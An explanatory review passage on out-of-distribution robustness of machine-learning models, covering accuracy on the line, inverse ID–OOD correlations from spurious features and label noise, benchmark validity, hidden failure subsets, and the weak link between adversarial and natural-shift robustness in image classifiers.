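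The parallel has limits. The models that the researchers trained themselves had only about 420 million parameters (adjustable numbers), which is tiny by current standards. The tests also weren't chosen as out-of-distribution versions of the training text, so the curve describes how skill carries over from one task to another more than how a model performs after a change in the world. A predictable loss also doesn't guarantee useful answers. On one set of science questions, the Mamba models followed the curve closely but never did better than chance.

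Models that take both pictures and text may differ in robustness even when their accuracy is equal. *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Long-Horizon Vision-Language Models* (2026) scores how faithfully each step of a model's reasoning refers to what is visible. When two models had accuracies within 1 point of each other, the one with the higher score lost 4–7% less on out-of-distribution (OOD) tests. The score's correlation with OOD performance was 0.68 after controlling for accuracy. If this result holds up, how a model reaches its answers can help predict its robustness. However, the result is based on only eight models, each tested on three benchmarks, so the 24 data points are not independent.

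Outsiders may not know which test images are ID for a commercial model. *OODBench* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had 86.7% accuracy on a set of images labelled ID and 74.9% and 58.9% on two sets labelled OOD. But OpenAI hasn't published what GPT-4o was trained on, so outsiders can't tell how closely any of the three sets resembles its training data. To calculate the model's effective robustness, they would need an ID test that matches that data, and only the developer can build one.

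## When does higher ordinary accuracy fail to help?

A model can gain ordinary accuracy from features that stop working after a shift. The extra accuracy doesn't carry over to the new data, and relying on those features can even make the model less accurate there. The experiments that established accuracy on the line also provided the first clear evidence of this.

Miller and colleagues trained networks to decide whether a patch of tissue contained breast cancer, then tested them on slides from a hospital that wasn't in the training data. The hospitals stained and scanned their slides differently. Among models with 95% ID accuracy, OOD accuracy ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The spread stayed large when they averaged each model over ten training runs, so a few unlucky runs can't explain it. Pretraining on ImageNet didn't tighten the relation between ID and OOD accuracy,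 and heavily distorting the training images narrowed the spread without removing it. One possible cause is that patches from the same slide or hospital look alike, which could make the ID test too easy to separate good models from bad ones.

### Inverse correlations

With a spread like that, a tester can infer very little about robustness from ordinary accuracy. An inverse correlation would be worse, because anyone who picked the most accurate model would tend to get a less robust one.

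The gulls and sparrows from earlier show how this could happen. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training photographs. Suppose that a classifier looking only at beaks is right 85% of the time everywhere, and that we let it follow the background instead on a randomly chosen share of the photographs. Its accuracy then depends on how often the background still matches the bird in the new place:

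| Share decided by background | ID accuracy | OOD, background matches 90% | OOD, background matches 50% | OOD, background matches 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Half | 90% | 87.5% | 67.5% | 45% |
| All | 95% | 90% | 50% | 5% |

In the first new place, ID and OOD accuracy rise together, even though the classifier in the bottom row ignores the birds completely. OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises only when the background gives the correct label less often than the beak does, here less than 85% of the time.

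Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found such downward trends on the tumour images. They took ten networks trained from different random initialisations, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer with ten random seeds per network. They saved a classifier after each of ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers. For nearly all ten networks, the classifiers with slightly higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy.

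The differences in ID accuracy were tiny, so they looked for classifiers that varied more. They trained 24 copies of the last layer at once and added a penalty to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}} + \lambda \sum_{i<j} \nabla g_i \cdot \nabla g_j$$

Here $g_i$ is the $i$-th copy, and its gradient $\nabla g_i$ shows which features its output is sensitive to. The product is large when two copies are sensitive to the same features, so the penalty pushes them to use different ones. $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength, and the full loss sums the penalty over the training images. With these 24,000 extra classifiers, OOD accuracy clearly rose with ID accuracy up to a point and then fell.

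An earlier survey by Wenzel and colleagues missed this trade-off, reporting none on any dataset. Teney and colleagues could reproduce that result from their own data by keeping only the classifiers trained for ten passes and plotting all ten groups together, which turned the downward trends into a vertical column of points. Testing many network designs doesn't necessarily reveal the trade-off, since different designs often learn similar features.

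Researchers make the problem worse when they save a model at several points in training and keep the version with the best ID accuracy, as they usually do. In the gull example, that rule would always keep the bottom row of the table. Researchers would never plot the classifiers that do best in the new place, and the plot would then seem to confirm that nothing better existed.

Teney and colleagues also found inverse correlations between ID and OOD accuracy, to varying degrees, on four of five datasets besides the tumour images, this time with standard training methods and no diversity penalty. One was Waterbirds, which shows land birds and water birds against land or water backgrounds. On that dataset, ID and OOD accuracy peaked at clearly different points in training. To stop training at the best point for OOD accuracy, a developer needs labelled examples from the new conditions, or at least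 from similar ones.

### Noisy labels

Wrong labels in the training data can push a model towards features that will fail. Suppose 20% of the labels are wrong and a network trains until it fits every label. The core feature can't help with the mislabelled examples, because it predicts the correct label. The network has to memorise them using whatever else distinguishes them.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, worked out when this ruins OOD accuracy. Their classifier works like the one in the toy theory of the line, going by the sign of a weighted total. Some features carry the signal and the rest are nuisance features, which have nothing to do with the label. The shift changes only the nuisance features. They prove that OOD errors become likely under three conditions:

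- The classifier really uses the nuisance features. It gives $n$ of them weights whose sizes lie between $\tau$ and $M$.
- The shift pushes against the classifier. On average it moves the total towards the wrong answer by at least $\gamma$ per unit of weight on those features.
- The classifier's totals are small enough for that push to overturn them. The largest total, $C$, is at most $\tau\gamma n$.

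For an input with a positive total, the probability that the shift flips the answer is then at least

$$1 - e^{-\Gamma}, \qquad \Gamma = \frac{n\,(\tau\gamma - C/n)^2}{2\sigma^2 M^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of the shift in each feature. Take weights of 0.1 on every nuisance feature, $\gamma = \sigma = 0.25$ and $C = 1$. With 40 nuisance features in use, $\Gamma$ is 0 and the guarantee is empty. With 50, at least 63% of the answers flip, and with 80 almost all of them do.

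More training data can raise ID accuracy while lowering OOD accuracy. This happened in a simulation with one signal feature, 299 nuisance features and 20% wrong labels. Larger training sets helped the classifier learn the signal, which raised ID accuracy, but they also contained more wrong labels. The classifier memorised these by spreading its weight over more nuisance features, which lowered OOD accuracy. When all the labels were correct, both accuracies rose with more data.

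Sanyal and colleagues met the second condition in their simulation by moving every nuisance feature against the sign of its weight in each trained classifier. They chose each shift after seeing the classifier, as an attacker would. As they turned the shift towards a right angle with the weights, the usual upward line between ordinary and shifted accuracy returned, much as the toy theory of random directions would predict. So a natural shift will do this kind of damage only if something makes it oppose what the models have learned. Spurious features can cause this, since many models learn the same shortcut and one change in the world can break it for all of them.

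Their experiment with coloured digits used images of handwritten digits, labelled by whether each digit was below 5. They flipped some of the labels at random, then coloured the digits so that colour partly predicted the (possibly wrong) label. The link between colour and label was 0.35 in one part of the training data and 0.7 in the other. In the test data it was 0.1, and every label was correct. They trained small networks of many widths until each one fitted the training data perfectly. Networks with higher ID accuracy also had higher OOD accuracy when there was little label noise, but lower OOD accuracy when there was a lot.

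They then trained about 400 networks on satellite images in which the region of the world predicted the label 90% of the time. This let them remove one ingredient at a time:

| Training condition | Relation between ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|
| Noisy labels, region predicts label, network fits every label | Inverse |
| Correct labels, region predicts label, network fits every label | Positive |
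| Noisy labels, region predicts label, network doesn't fit every label | Positive but weaker |
| Noisy labels, region doesn't predict label | Almost none |

In this setting, the inverse correlation appeared only when the noise, the spurious feature and the perfect fit were all present. The noise was extreme, with each label corrupted with probability 0.5, so the experiment is little evidence of how often this happens in practice. Noise can't be the only cause of an inverse correlation, because Teney and colleagues found one without adding any. Both sets of results suggest that long training is a risk. The tumour classifiers became less accurate on data from the new hospital as they made more passes through the training data, and the satellite networks that stopped training before fitting every label still showed a positive correlation.

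### Tests without a harmful change

If spurious features are common, it is odd that upward lines are common too. An earlier result was puzzling in a similar way. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared methods designed to help models cope with new kinds of data, and found that carefully tuned ordinary training did as well as the best of them on seven datasets. Either the methods didn't work, or the datasets didn't contain the problems they were designed to fix.

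Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the benchmarks are at fault. They call a benchmark misspecified when its OOD data don't contain a change in spurious correlations that would hurt a model relying on them. They derive the conditions under which a shift does reveal such reliance, and when those conditions hold, accuracy on the line disappears. According to *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier abstract from the same line of work, a shift meets this requirement when the spurious correlation reverses on the new data or becomes weak enough relative to the noise.

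In the gull example, the new place where the background matches 90% of the time doesn't meet this requirement. The correlation has weakened from 95%, so the distribution has shifted, but a classifier that ignores the birds still gets the best score. The place where it matches 50% of the time does meet the requirement, because using the background lowers accuracy there.

(The implication runs only one way. A dataset might lack an upward line because the shift is so severe that every model fails, and that would reveal nothing about spurious features either.)

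Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model trained to recognise collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis, so the model learned to detect the tube. If patients at another hospital are also X-rayed with the tube in place, the model will seem robust, but it will fail on untreated patients, for whom the diagnosis matters most.

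Whether a shift is harmful also depends on what the training data contained. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) used coloured digits in three groups, with links between colour and label of +90%, +80% and −90%. Standard methods had high accuracy on the first two groups and low accuracy on the third, where the link was reversed. Adding a fourth group with a link of +70% still left a large gap between the worst group and the rest. When the fourth group had a link of −80% instead, so that the training data included a reversed link, accuracy on the worst group came much closer to the rest.

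Salaudeen and colleagues found that most of the leading datasets still show accuracy on the line, so they argue that a good score there is poor evidence that a model avoids spurious features. They recommend looking for natural events that break old correlations, such as a pandemic. A defender of the standard datasets could reply that they record real shifts, and that if few of these are harmful, harmful shifts may just be rare. That would be a fair point about the average deployment, but a particular hospital could still face a harmful shift.

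### Disagreement among harder tests

Researchers have also built tests for reliance on spurious correlations, but these tests rank methods differently. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) compared published results for methods designed to reduce this reliance. They scored each method on the group where it did worst, such as water birds on land. The best method on Waterbirds was the second-worst on NICO++, and across all methods, scores on the two datasets were negatively correlated.

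They propose that a valid test should meet three requirements. Ordinary training should do much worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and the test should agree most with other tests that pose a similar problem. To compare the problems, they measure how much of a task's difficulty comes from the spurious feature:

$$K = \log \frac{P(\text{labels of the worst group} \mid \text{reweighted model})}{P(\text{labels of the worst group} \mid \text{ordinary model})}$$

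The reweighted model is the same network, trained with extra weight on the rare groups so that it gains less from the shortcut. If it does much better on the worst group than the ordinary model, $K$ is high and the spurious feature was a large part of the difficulty. $K$ was 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++. NICO++ therefore seems hard for some other reason, which would explain why a method that fixes the shortcut in Waterbirds doesn't help there.

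One of the tests, ImageNetBG, failed all three requirements. Ordinary training did about equally well on all its groups, with a standard deviation of 0.65 points. Bell and colleagues suggest that someone with a new dataset choose a method by its results on the valid test with the closest $K$. This gave the best result on five of the eight datasets they tried it on, though sometimes by less than a point.

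### Searching for the hidden exceptions

An upward line over a whole dataset could also hide a group of examples on which the line runs downward. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, built a search method called OODSelect to find such groups. It works as follows:

1. Train many models on the same ID data and measure each one's ID accuracy.
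2. Test every model on every OOD example and record the results in a matrix $Z$, where $Z_{ij}$ is 1 if model $i$ gets example $j$ right and 0 if it doesn't.
3. Fix a subset size $S$. Search for the $S$ examples on which the models' accuracies have the lowest possible correlation with their ID accuracies.
4. Measure the correlation on that subset again, using models that played no part in the search.

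A small invented case shows what the search looks for:

| Model | ID accuracy | Images 1–4 | Images 5–6 | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0 right | 2 right | 2 right |
| B | 80% | 2 right | 1 right | 3 right |
| C | 90% | 4 right | 0 right | 4 right |

The models with higher ID accuracy do better over all six images but worse on images 5 and 6, so a search with $S = 2$ would choose those two.

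With tens of thousands of images nobody can check every subset. OODSelect therefore gives each example $j$ a number $s_j$ between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no, and adjusts these numbers gradually to minimise

$$\text{corr}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}},\, \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}^{\,s}\big) + \lambda\Big(S - \sum_j s_j\Big)^2$$

The first term is the correlation across models between ID accuracy and accuracy on the chosen examples, after the probit rescaling. The second keeps the size of the subset close to $S$. The resulting subset may not be the best possible one, and a subset with a negative correlation may not exist.

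The table lists the largest subset for each dataset that still had a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The ordinary correlation is sensitive to a few unusual models, while the rank correlation is less sensitive to them because it uses only the order of the models.

| OOD data | Correlation on all examples | Chosen subset | Correlation on subset | Rank correlation on subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 of 71,433 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
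| Online comments (toxic or not) | 0.98 | 25,000 of 52,823 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tumour images, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 of 129,838 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Tumour images, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 of 146,722 | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| Everyday photographs (VLCS) | 0.95 | 800 of 2,656 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camera-trap photographs | 0.89 | 1,500 of 6,122 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Sketches (PACS) | 0.81 | 250 of 3,929 | −0.30 | +0.35 |

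The X-rays are the most striking case. Salaudeen and colleagues plot a correlation of 0.86 over all the images and −0.60 over the subset of 55,000, although their full results give the slightly different values in the table. The exact figure matters little because the correlation changes quickly around that size, from −0.83 for 50,000 images to about zero for 60,000. If accuracy falls on the 55,000 images but rises over the full set, the remaining 16,433 must account for the overall increase.

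Among the other datasets, a smaller subset of 1,000 camera-trap photographs has a correlation of −0.77, but its rank correlation is only −0.22, so outlier models may explain much of the effect. In PACS, only about 6% of the images form an inverse subset, and the rank correlation there is positive, as it is for hospital 5. Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that outliers don't drive their results, which seems right for the X-rays and the comments but is hard to defend for these two.

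### Could the search have created the pattern?

A search might find a negative correlation by luck, because there are so many ways to choose 55,000 images from 71,433. The invented case above has only three models, so its result could easily be luck.

The best check against coincidence is to test on separate models. Salaudeen and colleagues used 60% of the models for the search, 20% for tuning it and 20% for the final measurement. A coincidence in the first group shouldn't reappear in the last, but it might if the groups contained near-copies of the same network. The researchers therefore repeated the test with whole families of designs kept apart, for example by searching with one family and testing on another. The correlations changed in strength, but the correlation for the X-ray subset was still negative.

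However, they did not hold out any images. The results show that new models fail in the same way on the same X-rays. To predict how models would perform on next year's X-rays, one would need to know what the chosen X-rays have in common.

Random subsets are a weaker control because the worry was about what a search could find among all possible subsets, and a random subset doesn't show that. The correlation was 0.84 on 55,000 X-rays picked at random, so shrinking the dataset doesn't by itself make it negative.

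The third control showed that difficulty alone doesn't reproduce the effect. It used the examples that the most models got wrong, which should show the same inverse pattern if OODSelect were just collecting images that are mislabelled or too hard to classify. For small subsets, their correlation was zero, perhaps because nearly every model failed on nearly every image and left no variation to measure. For the 7,500 most-misclassified X-rays, it was −0.44, compared with −0.98 for a subset of the same size selected by OODSelect.

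Wrong labels may also contribute. A better model is more likely to give the true answer, which the test counts as a mistake when the label is wrong. A set of mislabelled images would therefore produce a downward line even without a spurious feature. This could matter for the smaller subsets, but it is hard to believe that 77% of the X-rays have wrong labels.

The share of X-rays labelled "no finding" was nearly the same in the chosen set (39%) as in the full set (38%), so the search did not penalise models that lean towards one answer by picking mostly healthy or mostly sick patients. The chosen images did differ in other ways, with one category of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs appearing in 68% of them and 61% of the full set. The share showing medical devices also differed, which is at least suggestive given the earlier chest-tube example. But with so many images, even small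 differences are statistically significant, and these don't identify the feature that misled the models.

Most of the other datasets have no patient records or similar information to consult. Salaudeen and colleagues asked AI models to describe what set the chosen pictures apart, but judged answers such as "extreme weather conditions" too inconsistent to rely on. Choosing the images that look least like the training data didn't work either. The most distant images in CLIP's image space often still had a positive correlation, so an unfamiliar appearance and a broken shortcut seem to be separate problems.

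The chosen subsets are also specific to the models used in the search, which were fairly old designs trained on each dataset's own ID data. When Salaudeen and colleagues tested vision-language models that they had not trained on those data, the correlations on the chosen subsets were positive again, from 0.62 to 1.00. They warn against calling the vision-language models robust, because the ID and OOD images may both be unfamiliar to these models, or may both have been in the models' training data. As with ImageNet-A, a collection that is hard for the models used to choose it may be easier for others.

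## Do image models that resist attacks also handle natural shifts better?

Mostly they don't. Across large collections of image classifiers, a model's resistance to attacks barely helps predict how well it handles new photographs, once we account for its ordinary accuracy. Attack-resistant models have an advantage on some natural shifts, such as paintings and sequences of near-identical video frames, but even on these they are often less accurate than ordinary models.

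### Allowing for ordinary accuracy

Differences in ordinary accuracy can distort the comparison in either direction. Some models are better at everything, which can make two unrelated kinds of robustness seem to go together. Adversarial training, however, usually lowers ordinary accuracy and, with it, accuracy under natural shifts, which can make attack resistance itself look harmful.

Gu and colleagues found a correlation of nearly 0.95 between accuracy on video frames and accuracy on pictures with altered brightness, hue or saturation. Taori and colleagues repeated the comparison with effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy on shifted data minus what its ordinary accuracy predicts, and the correlations fell to between about 0.1 and 0.5. Some of the difference may arise because the two groups prepared the videos differently. Still, one network trained on pictures with altered saturation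 lost only 1 point of accuracy when saturation changed, compared with 12 for an ordinary network, but lost 18 points on video, where the ordinary network lost 19.

### 204 models and hardly any correlation

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. They measured resistance to attacks by each model's average accuracy under four versions of PGD, two with ℓ∞ budgets (0.5/255 and 2/255) and two with ℓ2 budgets (0.1 and 0.5). They measured resistance to corruptions by average accuracy across 38 distortions, such as noise, blur and artificial snow, each at five strengths. They compared both measures with effective robustness on natural shifts, leaving out the standard models they had used to fit the baseline for effective robustness.

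| Natural shift | Correlation with attack measure | Correlation with corruption measure |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | −0.05 | 0.24 |
| ObjectNet | −0.26 | −0.01 |
| Single frames from ImageNet videos | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| Single frames from YouTube videos | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures and other renditions) | 0.30 | 0.35 |

Even the highest of these correlations, 0.61, would account for only 37% of the variation between models (0.61 squared). On ObjectNet, the more attack-resistant models did slightly worse than expected from their ordinary accuracy.

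A correlation also doesn't mean that training against the synthetic shift will help with the natural one. Brightness changes and blur were among the corruptions most closely related to the dataset shifts, yet models trained on them gained no substantial effective robustness to those shifts.

The correlation of −0.05 for ImageNet-V2 is hard to interpret because nearly all the models lie close to the line on that test. Their effective robustness is between about −1.4 and +2.1 points, which leaves little variation for any other measure to predict. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 had about 60% accuracy averaged over the four attacks, against 21% for an ordinary ResNet-50, but their effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 was 0.5 and −0.8 points respectively. The network trained on 11,000 categories had the highest effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 but only 31% accuracy under attack. On ImageNet-R,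 effective robustness reaches 29 points, so there is more variation to predict, and its correlation with the attack measure is still only 0.30.

### Where attack resistance helps

The clearest exception is the video test of Taori and colleagues, which scores each model on its worst frame among an anchor frame and up to 20 near-identical neighbours. Adversarially trained models averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness on the ImageNet videos and 4.9 on the YouTube videos.

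However, their absolute accuracy was usually lower. On average, adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 scored 8.5 points below the ordinary version on the ImageNet videos and 0.7 points below it on the YouTube videos. Their accuracy fell less between the anchor and the worst frame, but it was already lower on the anchor.

The scoring seems to matter more than the use of video. Taori and colleagues found that effective robustness under attack had a correlation with effective robustness on the worst frame of 0.84 for the ImageNet videos and 0.70 for the YouTube videos. On single frames from the same videos, the correlations were 0.30 and 0.35. Attack resistance therefore predicts how consistent a model's answers are across near-identical pictures much better than it predicts whether the model will recognise the object in a single frame.

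Some attack-resistant models were also better in absolute terms on ImageNet-R. One adversarially trained network had effective robustness of 22.7 points and relative robustness of 5.7, but it also had layers that filter noise out of its internal signals, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from adversarial training. AdvProp, a method that uses adversarial examples to improve ordinary recognition, produced the most accurate model on ImageNet-R among those trained without extra data. That model had 57.8% accuracy and effective robustness of 7.5 points.

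Neighbouring video frames and paintings both vary an object's fine detail while keeping its overall form. Pixel values change slightly from one frame to the next, and brushstrokes replace a dog's fur in a painting, but the dog keeps its shape. An attack with a small budget can also alter fine detail, but it can't turn a chair upside down. Attack resistance doesn't help on ObjectNet, which includes photos of upside-down chairs.

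### The bend in ImageNet-A

Taori and colleagues found no relation between models' resistance to attacks and their performance on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that a particular ResNet-50 misclassified. If natural pictures chosen for being difficult worked like attacks, attack-resistant models should have done well on them.

As ImageNet accuracy increased across models, accuracy on ImageNet-A stayed nearly flat and then rose sharply. Models less accurate on ImageNet than a ResNet-50 scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, which is 0.5% for its 200 categories. Among models more accurate than a ResNet-50, each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least 8 percentage points on ImageNet-A.

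The selection can produce this bend by itself. Suppose that the same pictures are hardest for all models, and that the model used for selection gets 90% right. The new test then contains only the 10% it gets wrong, which are the hardest pictures, and any weaker model scores zero. Above 90%, each extra point of ordinary accuracy adds 10 points on the new test, so a model with 91% ordinary accuracy scores 10% and one with 92% scores 20%. If a better model had done the selecting, the bend would have appeared at a higher ordinary accuracy.

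Image models don't all fail on the same pictures. ImageNet-A is made of photographs that an ordinary ResNet-50 got wrong, and Liu and colleagues found that this network had 0.1% accuracy on it, well below chance. VGG16, an older network, had 2.8%, although it was 4.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 had 2.6%, although it was nearly 10 points less accurate on ImageNet than the ordinary one. Its higher score on ImageNet-A is little evidence that adversarial training helps with difficult photographs, because almost any change to the ordinary ResNet-50 would improve accuracy on this test.

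A similar thing happened with Swag, a multiple-choice test of common sense that its makers had filtered against the language models of the time. The best model scored 59% when the test came out. Two months later a new model, BERT, scored 86%, about the same as a human expert.

### Is there a trade-off?

Liu and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of the same designs in ARES-Bench, their benchmark of 55 models. They concluded that the two kinds of robustness trade off against each other, which is a stronger claim than a lack of correlation. Their results for the network ResNet-101 are fairly typical. The last column adds VGG16, an ordinary network whose ImageNet accuracy is close to that of the adversarially trained ResNet-101.

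| Test | ResNet-101, ordinary | ResNet-101, adversarially trained | VGG16, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 77.3% | 70.4% | 71.4% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 65.7% | 57.7% | 58.6% |
| ObjectNet | 19.1% | 11.8% | 12.5% |
| ImageNet-V (unusual viewpoints) | 13.6% | 8.4% | 10.1% |
| ImageNet-R (renditions) | 38.7% | 42.9% | 27.0% |
| Sketches | 26.4% | 25.1% | 16.9% |
| Photographs repainted by a program | 9.1% | 15.2% | 3.0% |

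The two versions of ResNet-101 do show a trade-off, since adversarial training lowered accuracy by 7.3 points on ObjectNet and 8 on ImageNet-V2. But the adversarially trained network does about as well as VGG16 on those two tests, so most of the loss there seems to come from its being a less accurate classifier in general. On renditions, it does much better than VGG16.

This reconciles the ARES-Bench results with the near-zero correlations. Liu and colleagues measured relative robustness, which falls on ObjectNet, while Taori and colleagues used effective robustness in their correlations, which hardly changes. Relative robustness matters for choosing between the two versions of ResNet-101, because the lost accuracy is real whatever its cause, but effective robustness is more relevant to whether attack resistance and natural robustness are the same property.

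VGG16 is only one comparison, and it has a different design. A large adversarially trained network, ConvNeXt-L, has almost the same ImageNet accuracy as an ordinary ResNet-152 (78.1% and 78.2%), but scores about 2 points lower on both ObjectNet and images from unusual viewpoints. Adversarial training may slightly reduce accuracy on those shifts, beyond the loss of ordinary accuracy.

The summary score in ARES-Bench also makes the trade-off look a bit broader than it is. It averages ten tests, including ImageNet itself, ImageNet-V2 and a relabelled version of ImageNet. ResNet-101's average fell from 36.8% to 33.4%, and those three tests account for about 60% of the fall.

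One design, the vision transformer (ViT), improved on average after adversarial training. The gains were again on renditions and sketches, where the accuracy of a medium-sized ViT rose from 32.8% to 50.7% and from 23.7% to 35.7%, respectively. Its accuracy fell slightly on ObjectNet and from 13.3% to 9.4% on unusual viewpoints.

The test viewpoints, like the worst video frames, were found by searching for a worst case. Adversarial training helps with the frames but not the viewpoints, so the kind of change seems to matter more than whether someone searched for it.

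### A newer and larger collection

*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) compared 326 models, including many newer ones. It divided each model's accuracy under attack by its ordinary accuracy, and did the same for its accuracy on shifted images. Like fitting a line, this corrects for ordinary accuracy, but more crudely. The rank correlation between the two ratios was −0.08, and the one between attack resistance and resistance to corruptions was 0.01. Neither differed significantly from zero.

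The result is surprising because the shifted pictures were renditions, sketches, repainted photographs, edge drawings and silhouettes. All of these keep an object's form and change its detail, so attack resistance should have been most likely to help here.

In a direct comparison of 11 networks with their adversarially trained counterparts, there was a slight benefit:

| | Ordinary | Adversarially trained |
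|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 82% | 74% |
| Share of that accuracy kept under attack | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| Share kept on shifted pictures | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Share kept on corrupted pictures | 0.66 | 0.62 |

The differences on shifted and corrupted pictures weren't significant. Multiplying the shares by ImageNet accuracy gives roughly 49% and 47% on the shifted pictures, so the adversarially trained networks were no better in absolute terms.

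Other changes to training improve one kind of robustness and reduce the other. Models trained on pictures with captions kept a much larger share of their accuracy on shifted pictures than ordinary networks with the same design (1.00 against 0.56), but a smaller share under attack (0.10 against 0.18). A set of modern training recipes had the reverse effect. With the longest recipe, the share of accuracy kept under attack rose from 0.12 to 0.47, but the share kept fell from 0.52 to 0.31 on shifted pictures and from 0.50 to 0.06 on corrupted pictures.

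Hesse and colleagues suggest that these recipes fit the network too closely to ImageNet. They link the pattern to longer training, but the shortest recipe, with a sixth as many passes through the data, had an even lower share on corrupted pictures, 0.04. Something else in the recipes, or in how these networks were tested, must be responsible. The comparison covers 19 networks under each of three recipes, and that many models with high attack resistance and poor results elsewhere would lower the overall correlation.

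Adversarial training also made the 11 networks rely much more on shape than on texture when the two conflicted, as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) offers little support for the idea that attack-resistant models see more like people in general, a trait that might help them cope with new situations. In the study, 17 top-ranked attack-resistant models classified 1,008 pictures, and the more resistant ones agreed with people no more than the others did. With only 17 models, the study could have missed a modest relationship.

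### What counts as an attack?

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They report in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* that attacks succeed less often against models with more training data, which seems at first to contradict the earlier results. If more varied data also improves natural robustness, as the CLIP experiments suggest, then perhaps one remedy works for both attacks and natural shifts.

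Their "attack success rate" is the share of correctly classified pictures that a model gets wrong after some change. They average it over six groups of changes:

- random changes in hue, saturation, contrast or brightness
- two groups of geometric patterns laid over the picture
- manipulations with objects from COCO, another image collection
- standard corruptions such as noise and blur
- the renditions in ImageNet-R

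No attack in the set uses a model's gradients to search for the most damaging change, which Zimmerli and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. A random change of hue is an ordinary synthetic shift, and ImageNet-R is a natural one, so the average mainly measures how well models handle altered and unfamiliar pictures.

The choice of attack greatly affects the results for CLIP. In their results, attacks succeeded less often against CLIP and similar models than against any other group, at 27.9% on average. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, attacked a CLIP model with changes of up to 4/255 aimed at its weaknesses, and the model's accuracy fell to 0% on all six of their test collections.

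Training data also has less effect on attack success once model size is accounted for. Attack success fell by 3.16 points for every tenfold increase in training images, but models trained on more images also tended to be larger. When Zimmerli and colleagues separated the two effects, attack success fell by 0.46 points with tenfold more data and by 12.53 points with a tenfold larger model. With model size held fixed, going from the smallest training set to the largest would lower attack success by about 2 points.

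### Does attack resistance survive a shift?

Real-world attackers will often work with unfamiliar pictures, so it also matters whether a defence that works on ImageNet still works on ObjectNet. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested 706 models built to resist attacks. They attacked the models on shifted data, half of it natural and half corrupted. Separately, they kept the data familiar and used six attacks unlike the ones the models had trained against. Two of these had a larger budget or a different distance measure. The other four didn't use ℓ∞ or ℓ2 budgets, and one of them moved pixels slightly.

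| Training data and attack | Average loss on shifted data | Average loss against new attacks | Predicted ceiling on shifted data | Predicted ceiling against new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 18 points | 18 points | 66% | 52% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 points | 42 points | 71% | 35% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 27 points | 22 points | 43% | 52% |

The losses are large but predictable for most data shifts. Accuracy under attack on familiar data and accuracy under attack on shifted data fall close to a line, with an R² above 0.9 in most cases, so attack resistance has its own version of accuracy on the line. But on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack on familiar data had no evident relation to unattacked accuracy on shifted data, and on ImageNet the relation was weak.

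Li and colleagues obtained the ceilings by extending each line to a hypothetical model that resists every attack on familiar data. They conclude that existing methods are unlikely ever to give high resistance on shifted data. But the ceilings depend heavily on the choice of scale. The lines were fitted to raw percentages. On the probit scale, 100% is infinitely far away, so any upward-sloping line would predict 100% on the shifted data too. The raw line may be fine for slightly better models, but the leading CIFAR-10 method resists 70.7% of attacks on familiar data, so extending the line to 100% is a large extrapolation.

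They also observe that the strongest models lose the most resistance, which they describe as diminishing returns. This is true in percentage points. Averaged over shifted data and new attacks, the leading method falls from 70.7% to 40.1%, while a much weaker one falls from 43.3% to 25.0%. But both lose a similar proportion of their resistance, a little over 40%.

Some methods' results are far from the average. One method, HAT, lost 46 points of attack resistance when the images contained a common kind of random noise, while the average model lost 9. Another, HE, ranked 70th on familiar data and attacks but third overall under shifts, because it kept 46.2% accuracy against the new attacks, compared with 35.8% for the leading method.

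The new attacks also suggest that attack resistance may not be a single property. Resistance to the ℓ∞ attack used in training predicted resistance to ℓ2 attacks and to ℓ∞ attacks with larger budgets well, but on CIFAR-10 it had almost no relation to resistance against the attack that moves pixels around. If resistance to one attack doesn't carry over to another on the same pictures, it would be strange for it to carry over to natural shifts in general.

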